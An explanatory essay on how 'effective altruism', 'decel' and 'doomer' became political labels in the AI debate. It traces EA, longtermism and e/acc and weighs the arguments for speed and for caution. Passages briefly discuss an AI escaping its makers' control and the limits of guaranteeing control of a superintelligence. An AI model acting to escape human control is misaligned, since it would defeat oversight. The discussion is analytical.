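# Effective altruism and AI safety as political targets: "decels", "doomers" and accelerationists in the fight over AI

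## Effective altruism, AI safety and accelerationism before they became labels

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Accelerationists, in this debate, are people who want AI built faster and with few restrictions. Since 2022 they have often used "effective altruism" as shorthand for AI safety and for opposition to AI in general. The usage has reached the US government, where the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune with Beatrice Nolan in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. EA and AI safety began separately, partly merged, and still disagree about a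 good deal.

### From famine relief to effective altruism

In November 1971 about nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer asked what people in rich countries owed them. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued from the principle that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of similar moral weight ought to do so. In his example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a child's death.

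Most readers accept that much, but the principle becomes harder to accept because it makes no exception for distance or for other people's inaction. A stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as the child in the pond, and a person's duty doesn't shrink because others could help but don't. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, not an act of generosity, and that it is wrong to buy new clothes for the look of them when the money could feed a starving person.

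Singer conceded that people can often judge better what their neighbours need, but he thought expert observers in famine areas had largely removed this advantage. That is a factual claim, and his principle alone doesn't tell a donor which charity to pick. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers at Oxford, took up this practical question. In 2009 they founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and pledged a total of $21 million. In *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, Giving What We Can credits Singer's essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement.

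Effective altruists commonly choose between causes by scoring each problem on its importance (how much value a solution would create), its tractability (what fraction of it extra resources would solve) and its neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which applies the same thinking to careers. Its best-known early idea was "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job, in finance for instance, and donating much of the salary.

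The movement got its name only in December 2011, when a small group of members voted on what to call the legal parent that the two organisations needed so that they could pay staff. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" over names built on "rational" and "strategic" altruism. Until then, they had jokingly used the term "super-hardcore do-gooder" for people like themselves. The founders intended the Centre to be a legal entity with no public role, and MacAskill thought the idea too abstract to catch on.

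The phrase had already appeared in 2003, though, when a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" was posted on the wiki of SL4, an online discussion group about superhuman AI. The page's author argued that a donor with $1,000 would do more good by supporting work on the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, than by giving to an AIDS foundation. Nothing shows that the Oxford voters took the phrase from this page, but it complicates the usual account, in which effective altruism began as a charity movement and took up AI late.

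### Longtermism and the move towards AI

Singer had argued that distance in space makes no moral difference, and longtermists say the same about distance in time. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations is a key moral priority of our time. Philosophers also defend a much more demanding version, strong longtermism, which Greaves and Tarsney define in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* as roughly the thesis that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today.

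The argument begins by supposing that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable, and that ten billion people live in each century. Ten million centuries at that population would contain 10¹⁷ people, so a 0.1% chance of surviving that long gives an expected 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. An action that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then add roughly a hundred thousand lives in expectation. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) adds to this calculation the moral premise that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

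The argument also requires that someone alive now can change the far future in a predictable way. This is its weakest step, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, look for exceptions in states of the world that persist once they arrive, most obviously extinction. Longtermists are therefore interested in existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, and in AI, which they count among the most likely causes of such a loss.

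Critics have objected to the arithmetic because someone who always favors a tiny probability of an enormous payoff looks like a fanatic. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives the two authors' tentative reply that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities may not be so tiny anyway. *Against longtermism*, a response to the paper's 2020 draft, raises a different objection. In one of the draft's examples, a donor called Shivani may do more expected good by funding AI safety than by funding poverty reduction. The critic objects that, by fiddling with the numbers, one could use the same reasoning to take the funding from any charity. The reply about fanaticism doesn't really answer this objection, which concerns the freedom to choose the inputs, because larger probabilities would also be guesses.

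In the same paper, Greaves and MacAskill also limit what longtermism can demand. Their argument about what we ought to do relies on a premise that applies only when the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and the action violates no serious moral constraint. That premise alone does not justify lying or stealing for the sake of the future.

Surveys suggest that the movement partly followed its philosophers towards longtermism. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reported that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. By the 2024 edition, AI risk and global health were tied as the top causes, each rated a top or near-top priority by about 70% of respondents. When asked how EA should divide its resources, respondents on average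 gave about 37% to people alive in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. They split into camps over whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration, and the average answer was neutral.

A good part of the effective altruism movement is not longtermist and would still rather fund malaria nets. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists, since someone who expects dangerous systems within ten years need not consider future generations to be concerned. In practice, though, the two views go together. Respondents who rated AI risk highly wanted to give almost twice as much to longtermist causes as those who did not.

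### Four things under one name

The labels run together EA, the rationalist community, AI safety as a research field, and campaigns to slow or pause AI.

The rationalist community formed around the blog LessWrong, where many arguments about AI risk were first worked out. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the blog in 2009, after several years of writing essays on reasoning, probability and cognitive bias. Rationalists want to form true beliefs and act well on them, and many came to think that superhuman AI might end humanity. Effective altruism (EA) started from Singer's argument about a child drowning in a pond, and a person can accept either set of ideas without the other. The two groups overlapped heavily at first. In 2014, 39.1% of respondents to the EA survey had first heard of EA through LessWrong. By 2024 the figure was in single digits, although about a fifth of respondents still said the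 site was important in getting them involved.

AI safety is a field defined by the problem it works on. Its researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, study how training goes wrong, and try to understand what happens inside neural networks. EA money and recruits helped build the field, but people can do this work for a salary, out of scientific curiosity, or because a government asked for it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, is part of AI safety, but it is a state body, not an EA charity or a campaign for a pause. Conversely, GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar, is as close to the origins of EA as any organisation and has nothing to do with AI safety.

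Pause campaigners, such as the protest group PauseAI, want companies or governments to stop or delay the training of more powerful systems. People can work on AI safety without sharing this aim, and much safety research takes place inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. A leader from The Economist, also carried by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, points out that EAs helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic and probably sped AI up by adding competitors. It also says that leading EAs now want to slow AI development. Both claims can be true, so the label "EA" is a poor guide to what a given person wants done.

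People could also sympathise with effective altruism without joining it. Elon Musk spoke at an EA conference in 2015 and called MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* "a close match for my philosophy", but he never joined the movement, and he later founded a frontier AI lab of his own.

### Who effective altruists are

The usual description of effective altruists comes from the 2024 EA survey. About 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre left and 4.5% on the right. Respondents were 68.8% male and 75% white, with a mean age of 32.4. Forlini cites these figures as part of the reason EA makes such a convenient political target, and credits them to the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum published the results, but Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, ran the survey.

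The survey's 2,078 respondents were volunteers. The invitation was open to anyone who identified with EA or had any contact with it, "however loosely", and offered a prize draw for $1,000 to give to charity. About 29% of respondents came through a direct email, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten, a rationalist blog. These sources affected some answers. When the analysts excluded people who came through 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of EA from that organisation fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that there is no list of all effective altruists to check the sample against, and suspects that less committed people are under-represented.

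Sampling alone could not easily explain a gap as wide as 70% to 4.5%, so the broad picture is probably right, though the exact percentages are less reliable. "Left-leaning" also includes a range of positions. Among respondents who had called themselves left in 2022 and whose answers the analysts could match two years later, about 27% had moved to the centre left.

### The money, and the collapse of FTX

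A few very rich donors have paid for much of this. The largest are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who intend to give away most of their fortune through their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation gave largely through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, since renamed, that grew out of GiveWell. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, has supported both EA and rationalist organisations.

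Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the most famous case of earning to give. His FTX Foundation, launched in February 2021, made grants to several EA organisations. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt and the foundation closed. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The damage to EA's reputation was more complicated than the loss of money. Before the collapse, criticism of EA had come mostly from philosophers and people who work in charities. Afterwards, newspaper readers who had never heard of Singer learned of the movement through a fraud trial, and critics had a concrete case for their old suspicion that people who calculate the greatest good will excuse crimes committed in pursuit of it. EA's own doctrine did not permit such crimes. In 2019, MacAskill had endorsed a definition that asks people to do the most good "without violating constraints".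 This is a fair defence of the theory, but the public complaint was about whom the movement had trusted and celebrated.

Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers surveyed members of the movement for Rethink Priorities in the winter of 2023–24 and found that satisfaction with the community had declined since FTX's collapse. Participation in the main survey also appeared to drop, with 3,245 people answering its question on gender in 2022 and 1,916 in 2024, though a change in publicity could account for some of that. Over the same two years, earning to give, the strategy that Bankman-Fried had made notorious, rose from 10.2% to 15% of respondents.

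Outsiders did not yet equate EA with AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What's Effective Altruism?* (2023), published two months after the bankruptcy, gave malnutrition, malaria and access to health care as examples of the movement's concerns.

### The older accelerationism

The idea behind accelerationism goes back to *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari wondered whether the revolutionary course might be to push the market's dissolving force further instead of resisting it, to "accelerate the process". In the 1990s Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students at the University of Warwick, mixed this idea with cyberpunk novels and jungle music. They described capitalism as a process that keeps revolutionising itself until artificial intelligence surpasses and eliminates humanity, and Land wrote about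 that prospect almost enthusiastically. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the name "accelerationism" in 2010 as a term of criticism. People then took it in incompatible directions. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to use automation to get beyond capitalism, Land rejected democracy in favour of states run like companies, and far-right extremists used the word for violence meant to bring society down.

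Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and whose name parodies effective altruism. It kept Nick Land's view that markets and technology are a single self-propelling process that nobody should try to restrain, and that this process will lead to machines more intelligent than humans. It mostly dropped his pessimism, and its supporters present general AI as the solution to human problems and as the way to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.

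## How "e/acc", "decel" and "doomer" were coined and spread

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a spoonerism on the name of Amazon's founder, posted "Introducing effective accelerationism". He described e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and invited readers to join. Some replies were enthusiastic, while several people asked what e/acc was, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay sympathetic to the movement. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the tech industry, called its members "absolutely bonkers". Jezos has since admitted that the announcement was partly a joke.

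Jezos credited the name "e/acc" to a friend called Zesty. In early March 2023, he and a second pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, discussed the movement's origins in a live audio session on Twitter with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and several others. Jezos recalled that the group had bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety". "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," he said. These quotations come from an unofficial transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), whose wording is approximate.

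Effective accelerationism parodies more than effective altruism's name. Its founders kept EA's habit of maximising something but changed what they wanted to maximise. When an interviewer asked Jezos what "effective" meant, he said it meant finding the actions with "the highest impact on the expansion of the scope and scale of civilization". Émile Torres, a philosopher hostile to both movements, quotes this in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, along with Jezos's concession that the two "align on quite a few things". The founders also disliked EA's mood. In the March conversation, bayeslord attributed EA to Protestant guilt and said he didn't want to live that way.

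### From "proponents of deceleration" to "decels"

Beff Jezos and bayeslord published the fullest early statement of e/acc, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. They argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours whatever captures and uses more energy, and that people should help this process along. They credited an earlier post by a writer called Swarthy.

Neither "decel" nor "doomer" appears in this text. It refers to its opponents as "anti-AGI factions of EA" and "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. The wording is fairly careful compared with what followed. "Factions" allows for effective altruists with no opinion about AGI, and "proponents of deceleration" describes a policy that some people do support.

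By the March 2023 conversation, eight months later, the founders were using shorter words. Jezos talked about a "decel psyop", meaning pessimism spread by people who want to slow things down to control them. Another speaker, Amjad, complained that "the problem is the decels". Nobody asked what a decel was, so the word was probably already familiar in their circle.

Torres thinks "decel" is "presumably" a play on "incel", the name for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. It could also simply be short for "decelerationist", but related words support Torres's reading. In the same conversation Jezos spoke of "doomercel people", and Studio Dirt, an online culture publication, listed "safetycels" among the tech labels going around in 2023. Neither "doomer" nor "safety" contains "cel", so people were adding it as a suffix, and online that suffix comes from "incel". By 2023 at least, then,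 people who used "decel" could probably recognize the insult, whatever the person who first shortened the word intended.

"Doomer" is older and at first had nothing to do with AI. By 2008 it was in use on internet forums about peak oil, where people expected society to collapse once oil production declined. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a man in his twenties who smokes, wears a dark beanie and has stopped trying. Writers on climate change adopted the word soon afterwards.

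In March 2023, Jezos still used "doomer" in a sense close to the cartoon's. He worried about talented friends who were "completely doomerpilled because they read too much lesswrong or yud", "yud" being Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also described a "doomer rabbit hole" that can leave mathematicians and physicists nihilistic, and said that thinking about where life and intelligence were heading had pulled him out of his own. He was describing a state of mind that a person can get into and out of, whereas Studio Dirt later explained the term as a belief that AI will bring "a tragic end to humanity".

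Public events probably contributed to the change. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed. If "doomer" meant someone who took extinction seriously, it now nominally included executives who were building the world's most advanced systems.

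### A badge for profile names

In March 2023 Andreessen was not yet sure whether he counted as "a full effective accelerationist". He told the founders that the problem of the last fifty years had been stagnation and that society needed much faster growth, and asked whether that was e/acc. "Nailed it," Jezos replied. By October Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter name. Garry Tan, the president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, added it too, and Mindplex's *At All Costs* (2024) lists Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive, among those who put it in their bios.

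Bayeslord thought the name caught on because the founders published their principles with very little defence. They were busy and didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals on LessWrong. He found that "minimizing legibility helped minimize the attack surface area", meaning that critics had little to attack and sympathisers could add "e/acc" to their profiles without accepting its claims about thermodynamics.

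The label is therefore a weak guide to what its user believes. When a critic tied e/acc to older forms of accelerationism, Tan answered, "I am a moderate Democrat and centrist and e/acc is nonpartisan." Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, quotes the reply with some glee, because older accelerationists had always suspected that e/acc was just accelerationism for centrists. An informal Twitter poll found that e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. Other Twitter users treated all the labels as a fashion, and one called them "pronouns for tech people".

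Bayeslord, one of e/acc's founders, objected to claims that the movement opposed alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He said he valued it as reliability engineering, but added, "we also want the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen put much of this outlook in front of a larger audience. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, spends most of its length praising markets, cheap energy and economic growth. A section headed "The Enemy" comes near the end. For sixty years, he writes, a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked "against technology and against life" under twelve names:

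- "existential risk", "Precautionary Principle" and "risk management";
- "sustainability", "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for investors), "Sustainable Development Goals", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth";
- "social responsibility" and "stakeholder capitalism";
- "trust and safety" and "tech ethics".

Andreessen lists the names in a single sentence, starting with existential risk, and the grouping by subject here is not his. He adds that many of the ideas behind them derive from communism. The list is a strange mix, since banks and airlines practise risk management without wanting to hold back technology, and trust and safety is the usual name for the department that deals with fraud and abuse at an internet company.

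Effective altruism is not on the list, and the manifesto never uses the words "decel" or "doomer". Andreessen instead writes "deceleration", which he groups with "de-growth" and "depopulation" as part of one "nihilistic wish, so trendy among our elites". The manifesto still clearly draws on e/acc. Its closing list of "patron saints" begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith.

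Andreessen writes that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas", but he also criticizes the people who hold those ideas. A few paragraphs later he accuses them of *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for a bitterness that distorts a person's values. His most quoted claim, earlier in the text, is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that the resulting deaths are "a form of murder", which implies that someone is guilty of it.

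He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so whoever delays it is responsible for the deaths of people it would have saved. It is reasonable to say that delay can lead to deaths, since a cure that comes a year late saves fewer people. But murder requires an intention to kill, and he leaves out any deaths that faster AI might cause, which are the deaths that the people he accuses are worried about.

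Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. Few people were asking for that by name, though the March open letter gave Andreessen a real proposal to argue with. It called for a pause of at least six months in training any system stronger than GPT-4, which would have included systems that scientists might have used. But nothing in the letter expressed the wish for more suffering and death that he attributes to his enemies.

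His critics also stretched his words. The headline 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* puts "regulation" where Andreessen wrote "deceleration". He may well think that most regulation slows AI down, but a rule that makes a company report an accident need not delay anything. The article is on firmer ground about money. It points out that venture capitalists like Andreessen stand to gain if markets alone decide how people use AI. (404 Media had a small quarrel of its own with him: the article opens with a screenshot showing that he had blocked its writer on Twitter.)

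The firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reissued the podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answer questions about it.

### How the words reached the general public

The day after the manifesto appeared, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) said that arguments about AI safety often divide people who want AI paused or heavily restricted from optimists who oppose limits on innovation. It also said that Andreessen's opinion mattered in Washington because Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him and was due to host him at a forum on AI a week later.

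A month later the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within a week. Many reporters presented the affair as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. That description did not fit even Altman, who, as Torres points out, had asked for government regulation of advanced AI. Still, it gave newspapers a reason to explain two obscure terms. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, says "effective accelerationism" entered the mainstream with this episode. In *Effective obfuscation* she also notes that "effective altruists" had become a synonym for AI safety advocates or "AI doomers", and she warns against the usage because most people who care about the responsible development of AI are not effective altruists. Torres suggested "longtermists" as a more accurate name for the cautious camp, though not everyone in that camp is a longtermist.

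In December Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and found that the voices matched. Forbes said the exposure was in the public interest, while others called it doxing, or publishing someone's private identity against their will. Verdon had by then founded Extropic, a start-up developing AI hardware, so the best-known advocate of building AI as fast as possible hoped to sell equipment for it. His pseudonym had concealed this commercial interest, though having the interest doesn't make his arguments wrong.

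Verdon posted a photograph under his own name the next day and later appeared openly on podcasts. By the end of the month, Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, had explained to Fortune's business readers how to pronounce "e/acc" ("ee-ack") and what a "decel" was. The same month, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, warned a defence conference against the "move fast and break things" attitude that she associated with "effective acceleration". She had the name slightly wrong; "effective accelerationism" had begun as a joke on Twitter about a year and a half earlier.

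### What the labels do in an argument

Some uses of these words are fair. People who signed a letter asking for a pause did want to decelerate AI, and Torres, who has no sympathy for e/acc, calls Yudkowsky a "doomer" because Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone. The words become a problem when people apply them to others and use them instead of replying to them.

Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor, introduced a podcast conversation with Verdon by describing e/acc as a response to "the degrowth and doomer movements that sow distrust of technology". The phrase groups together two movements that want nearly opposite things. Advocates of degrowth want rich societies to produce and consume less. William MacAskill, the best-known longtermist, wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that technological stagnation "could increase the risks of extinction and permanent collapse", and made a moral case for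 settling space. His view of growth is much closer to Verdon's than to the degrowth movement's. Studio Dirt's list also obscures this difference by explaining "decels" as "de-growthers".

Grouping people this way saves effort because one objection seems to apply to everyone in the group. A speaker who has shown that degrowth would keep poor countries poor can then treat the question of AI testing as settled too.

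Accelerationists also use the labels to attribute motives to their opponents instead of answering their claims. In the March 2023 conversation, Jezos said of the people he called decels that "they just want top down control". Amjad suggested that rationalists crave a world government because they live without discipline or structure, saying "They want a daddy in control." Neither remark addresses whether advanced AI is dangerous. Someone might want power, or have an unhappy private life, and still be right that a system could escape its makers' control.

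Better arguments came up in the same conversation. Bayeslord said that his alarm went back to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In bayeslord's loose paraphrase, the paper recommended worldwide surveillance and a world government to protect civilisation from dangerous technologies. He also doubted that anyone could write rules to steer something as complicated as a civilisation over thousands of years. These are objections to a proposal, which its defenders can answer more easily than the charge of wanting a daddy.

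"Decel" also helps the person who uses it because its definition includes a verdict. The New Atlantis defines decels as "proponents of a passive, overly cautious approach to the future". Since the definition includes "overly", nobody can coherently say that the decels are right about a particular model. Andreessen's phrase "form of murder" works the same way. Anyone who accepts it has agreed that delay kills before considering what the delay would be for, so a request for three more months of testing looks like hostility to medicine.

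The 404 Media writer listed some technologies he loved, including hammers, his Nintendo Switch and indoor plumbing, but conceded that the list was "not going to stop anyone from calling me a 'decel'".

### Labels aimed at accelerationists

Opponents of e/acc have also produced many labels. Pam (2025) circulated an article from the technology site Techdirt titled *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein wrote of "reactionary futurism", which he called "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", arguing that its contempt for the public would turn people against growth. Mindplex called e/acc a "mind virus". Academics have used such labels too. The journal article *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) has a pun on "bro" and "oligarchy" in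 its title.

These labels also group unlike people together. "Broligarchy" describes a handful of billionaires and doesn't fit an anonymous programmer with "e/acc" in his profile. Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven related ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of general AI. The seven include EA, and Torres treats e/acc as an extension of the bundle. On their imagined map of ideologies, EA and accelerationism sit "about an inch apart". That may be right about visions of the distant future, since both camps hope for a civilisation spread across the stars. It is much less helpful to a legislator, because the two camps would give opposite advice about regulation. Torres does argue for the grouping at length, with quotations from both sides, and in more detail than Lonsdale does for his.

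Critics impute motives too. Gebru's "fanaticism + god complex", from her reaction to the launch, is no easier to verify than Amjad's theory about daddies. White finds it "interesting" that these philosophies so often suit people who are becoming "disgustingly wealthy". A financial motive is easier to check than *ressentiment*. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies and Verdon founded one, and readers are entitled to know both facts. A financial interest is a reason to examine a claim more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

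The Techdirt article casts e/acc as an enemy of humanity, accusing it of "subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative framed as inevitable". This has some basis in the founders' own words. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", meaning that the founders would not mind if machines succeeded humans. The charge of authoritarianism fits much less well, since the founders oppose central control throughout that text and Verdon himself spoke of "the decels and authoritarians" as one group. Each camp has accused the other of authoritarianism, e/acc because it fears a world government that would restrict AI, and its critics because they fear a few companies that would impose AI on everyone.

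The two sets of labels differ in who chose them. Members picked "e/acc" for themselves, so people like Tan can object when an outsider gets it wrong. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a post on the blog Turing Church, finds no reason to reject the label but calls for it to cover biotechnology, mind uploading and space travel as well as AI. Some people have called themselves "doomers" since the peak oil forums, and some who expect AI to end badly now do the same, often with resignation. "Decel" began as an insult and remains one. Decels have no founding text and no one who can speak for them, so their opponents are free to decide who they are and what they want.

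## The case for speed, the case for caution, and whether one line separates them

Accelerationists give four reasons for speed: physics favours civilisations that capture more energy, markets steer technology better than planners do, every year of delay means more deaths, and if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. The first two come from e/acc's founders and the last mostly from American nationalists. The reasons don't depend on one another, so someone who rejects the argument from physics can still accept the one about deaths.

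### What physics favours

Beff Jezos and bayeslord base *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how matter organises itself when energy keeps flowing through it. As they read him, matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turn it into entropy, mostly as waste heat. Living things do this, and by reproducing they do more of it. Intelligence helps them find new sources of energy. Companies and states do the same on a larger scale, and Jezos and bayeslord call capitalism "a form of intelligence" because it moves resources to the organisations that use them best. They conclude that the universe is biased towards bigger and smarter civilisations, and that people should go along with this "will of the universe".

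*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, finds no mistake in England's derivation. The problem is the conclusion the founders draw from it. England's equation gives the odds that a system ends up in one state rather than another. Those odds depend on how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the change could reverse itself, how much energy the system dissipates on the way, and how much that amount varies between possible routes. A state that dissipates more energy is more likely only if the other factors are equal, which they seldom are.

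The writer applies the equation to a tree and its patch of soil, enclosed by an invisible barrier that lets through only light and heat. The tree turns sunlight into heat, but bare soil would produce the same heat from the same sunlight, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage, and it eventually dies and rots. Mercury absorbs about as much sunlight in total as the Earth does, but has no life. The theory doesn't cover the universe as a whole, because England assumes that an outside force feeds energy into the system, and nobody knows of such a force outside the universe. England's result is compatible with life but doesn't predict it, and it gives no reason to think that history leads to ever larger civilisations, let alone to AGI.

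Even a real tendency in nature would not show that the outcome is good. The LessWrong writer notes that nature also produced infant death in abundance, and people have not deferred to it. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic complains that accelerationists answer this objection by saying that anyone who fights the universe will lose. That answer does not help their cause, because if the outcome is inevitable, nobody needs to campaign for it, and if regulators can prevent it, the tendency is too weak to settle what anyone should do.

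The argument depends on the value judgement that a larger and more intelligent civilisation is a better one. Many longtermists believe something similar, but people who believe it have to defend it on ethical grounds, because it doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

Another problem is that the founders' argument to "AGI alarmists" describes what the alarmists already fear. The founders say that higher forms of intelligence will win out because they are better at finding and using resources. They can be calmer about this partly because they don't mind if machines succeed humans, and partly because they expect those machines to be conscious. They write that "zombie" intelligences, with no inner life, would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this, which matters a great deal because a civilisation of unconscious machines would contain nobody to enjoy it. Still, the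 founders are not indifferent to extinction. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, calls that accusation disingenuous because Jezos has said that a world with less consciousness would be worth less.

### Markets, planners and mistakes

The same commenter thinks the camps differ mainly in whether they believe markets will align AI by themselves. Jezos and bayeslord do trust markets more than planners. They argue that planners have incomplete information, which gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and rely on models of society simple enough for a person to understand. If the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, everyone below them suffers. In a market, people try many things at once. The founders cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which they summarise as the rule that a population's average fitness rises faster the more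 its members vary in fitness. In their view, regulation slows improvement by reducing variety.

Much of this is the familiar case against central planning, and people can accept it without any views about entropy. Turing Church, for instance, favors e/acc's libertarian slant and describes its author as more moderate in practice.

The appeal to natural selection is less convincing. Selection improves a population because the unfit die out and the rest carry on. A market does something similar when a bad company goes bankrupt and its customers go elsewhere. This works only if the failure hurts the company that caused it and other people survive to learn from it. Ordinary failures meet those conditions, but the founders' opponents are worried about failures that don't. A company whose AI mostly harms people who never bought it may do very well, and if a failure killed everyone, nobody would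 be left to learn from it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares two sides of this dispute, as argued by guests in separate episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and new techniques to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. He compares this to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. He added that people can recover from a hacked computer but not from extinction.

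Neither argument settles the matter. The countermeasures LeCun cites are real, but they all followed failures that people survived, so they offer little evidence about a failure that people wouldn't survive. Yampolskiy shows at most that perfect safety is impossible. No technology is perfectly safe, and his argument doesn't show whether the chance of catastrophe is 50% or one in a million.

The market argument also applies more strongly to some rules than to others. Requiring every company to build its models in the same way would greatly reduce variety, but requiring companies to publish test results would leave them free to build what they like.

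### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen's charge that delay is "a form of murder" implies a number of deaths, which can be estimated. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) says that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 62 million a year. That is 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people.

Suppose AI would end all deaths once it arrived. If it were delayed by a year, 0.76% of the people now alive would die in the meantime, while extinction would kill all of them. For people now alive, the delay is therefore worth it only if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%.

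Even a superintelligence might not be able to prevent all deaths. If AI prevented only a tenth of them, a year's delay would mean 6.2 million more deaths, and cutting extinction risk by 0.076 percentage points, or about one in 1,300, would justify it. Counting years of life rather than lives would lower the threshold further in this case, because most people who die in any given year are old, while extinction would also kill children with decades ahead of them.

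Counting future people changes the answer far more. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with an argument for speed. Every second of delay in settling the stars means losing more than ten trillion potential lives, he writes, even if only biological humans count. But galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is only about 1% of a billion. Bostrom therefore estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worth it if it cuts the risk by one part in a billion.

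| Who counts, and what AI achieves | What a year's delay costs | Cut in risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive; AI ends all deaths | 62 million lives | 0.76 percentage points |
| People now alive; AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million lives | 0.076 percentage points |
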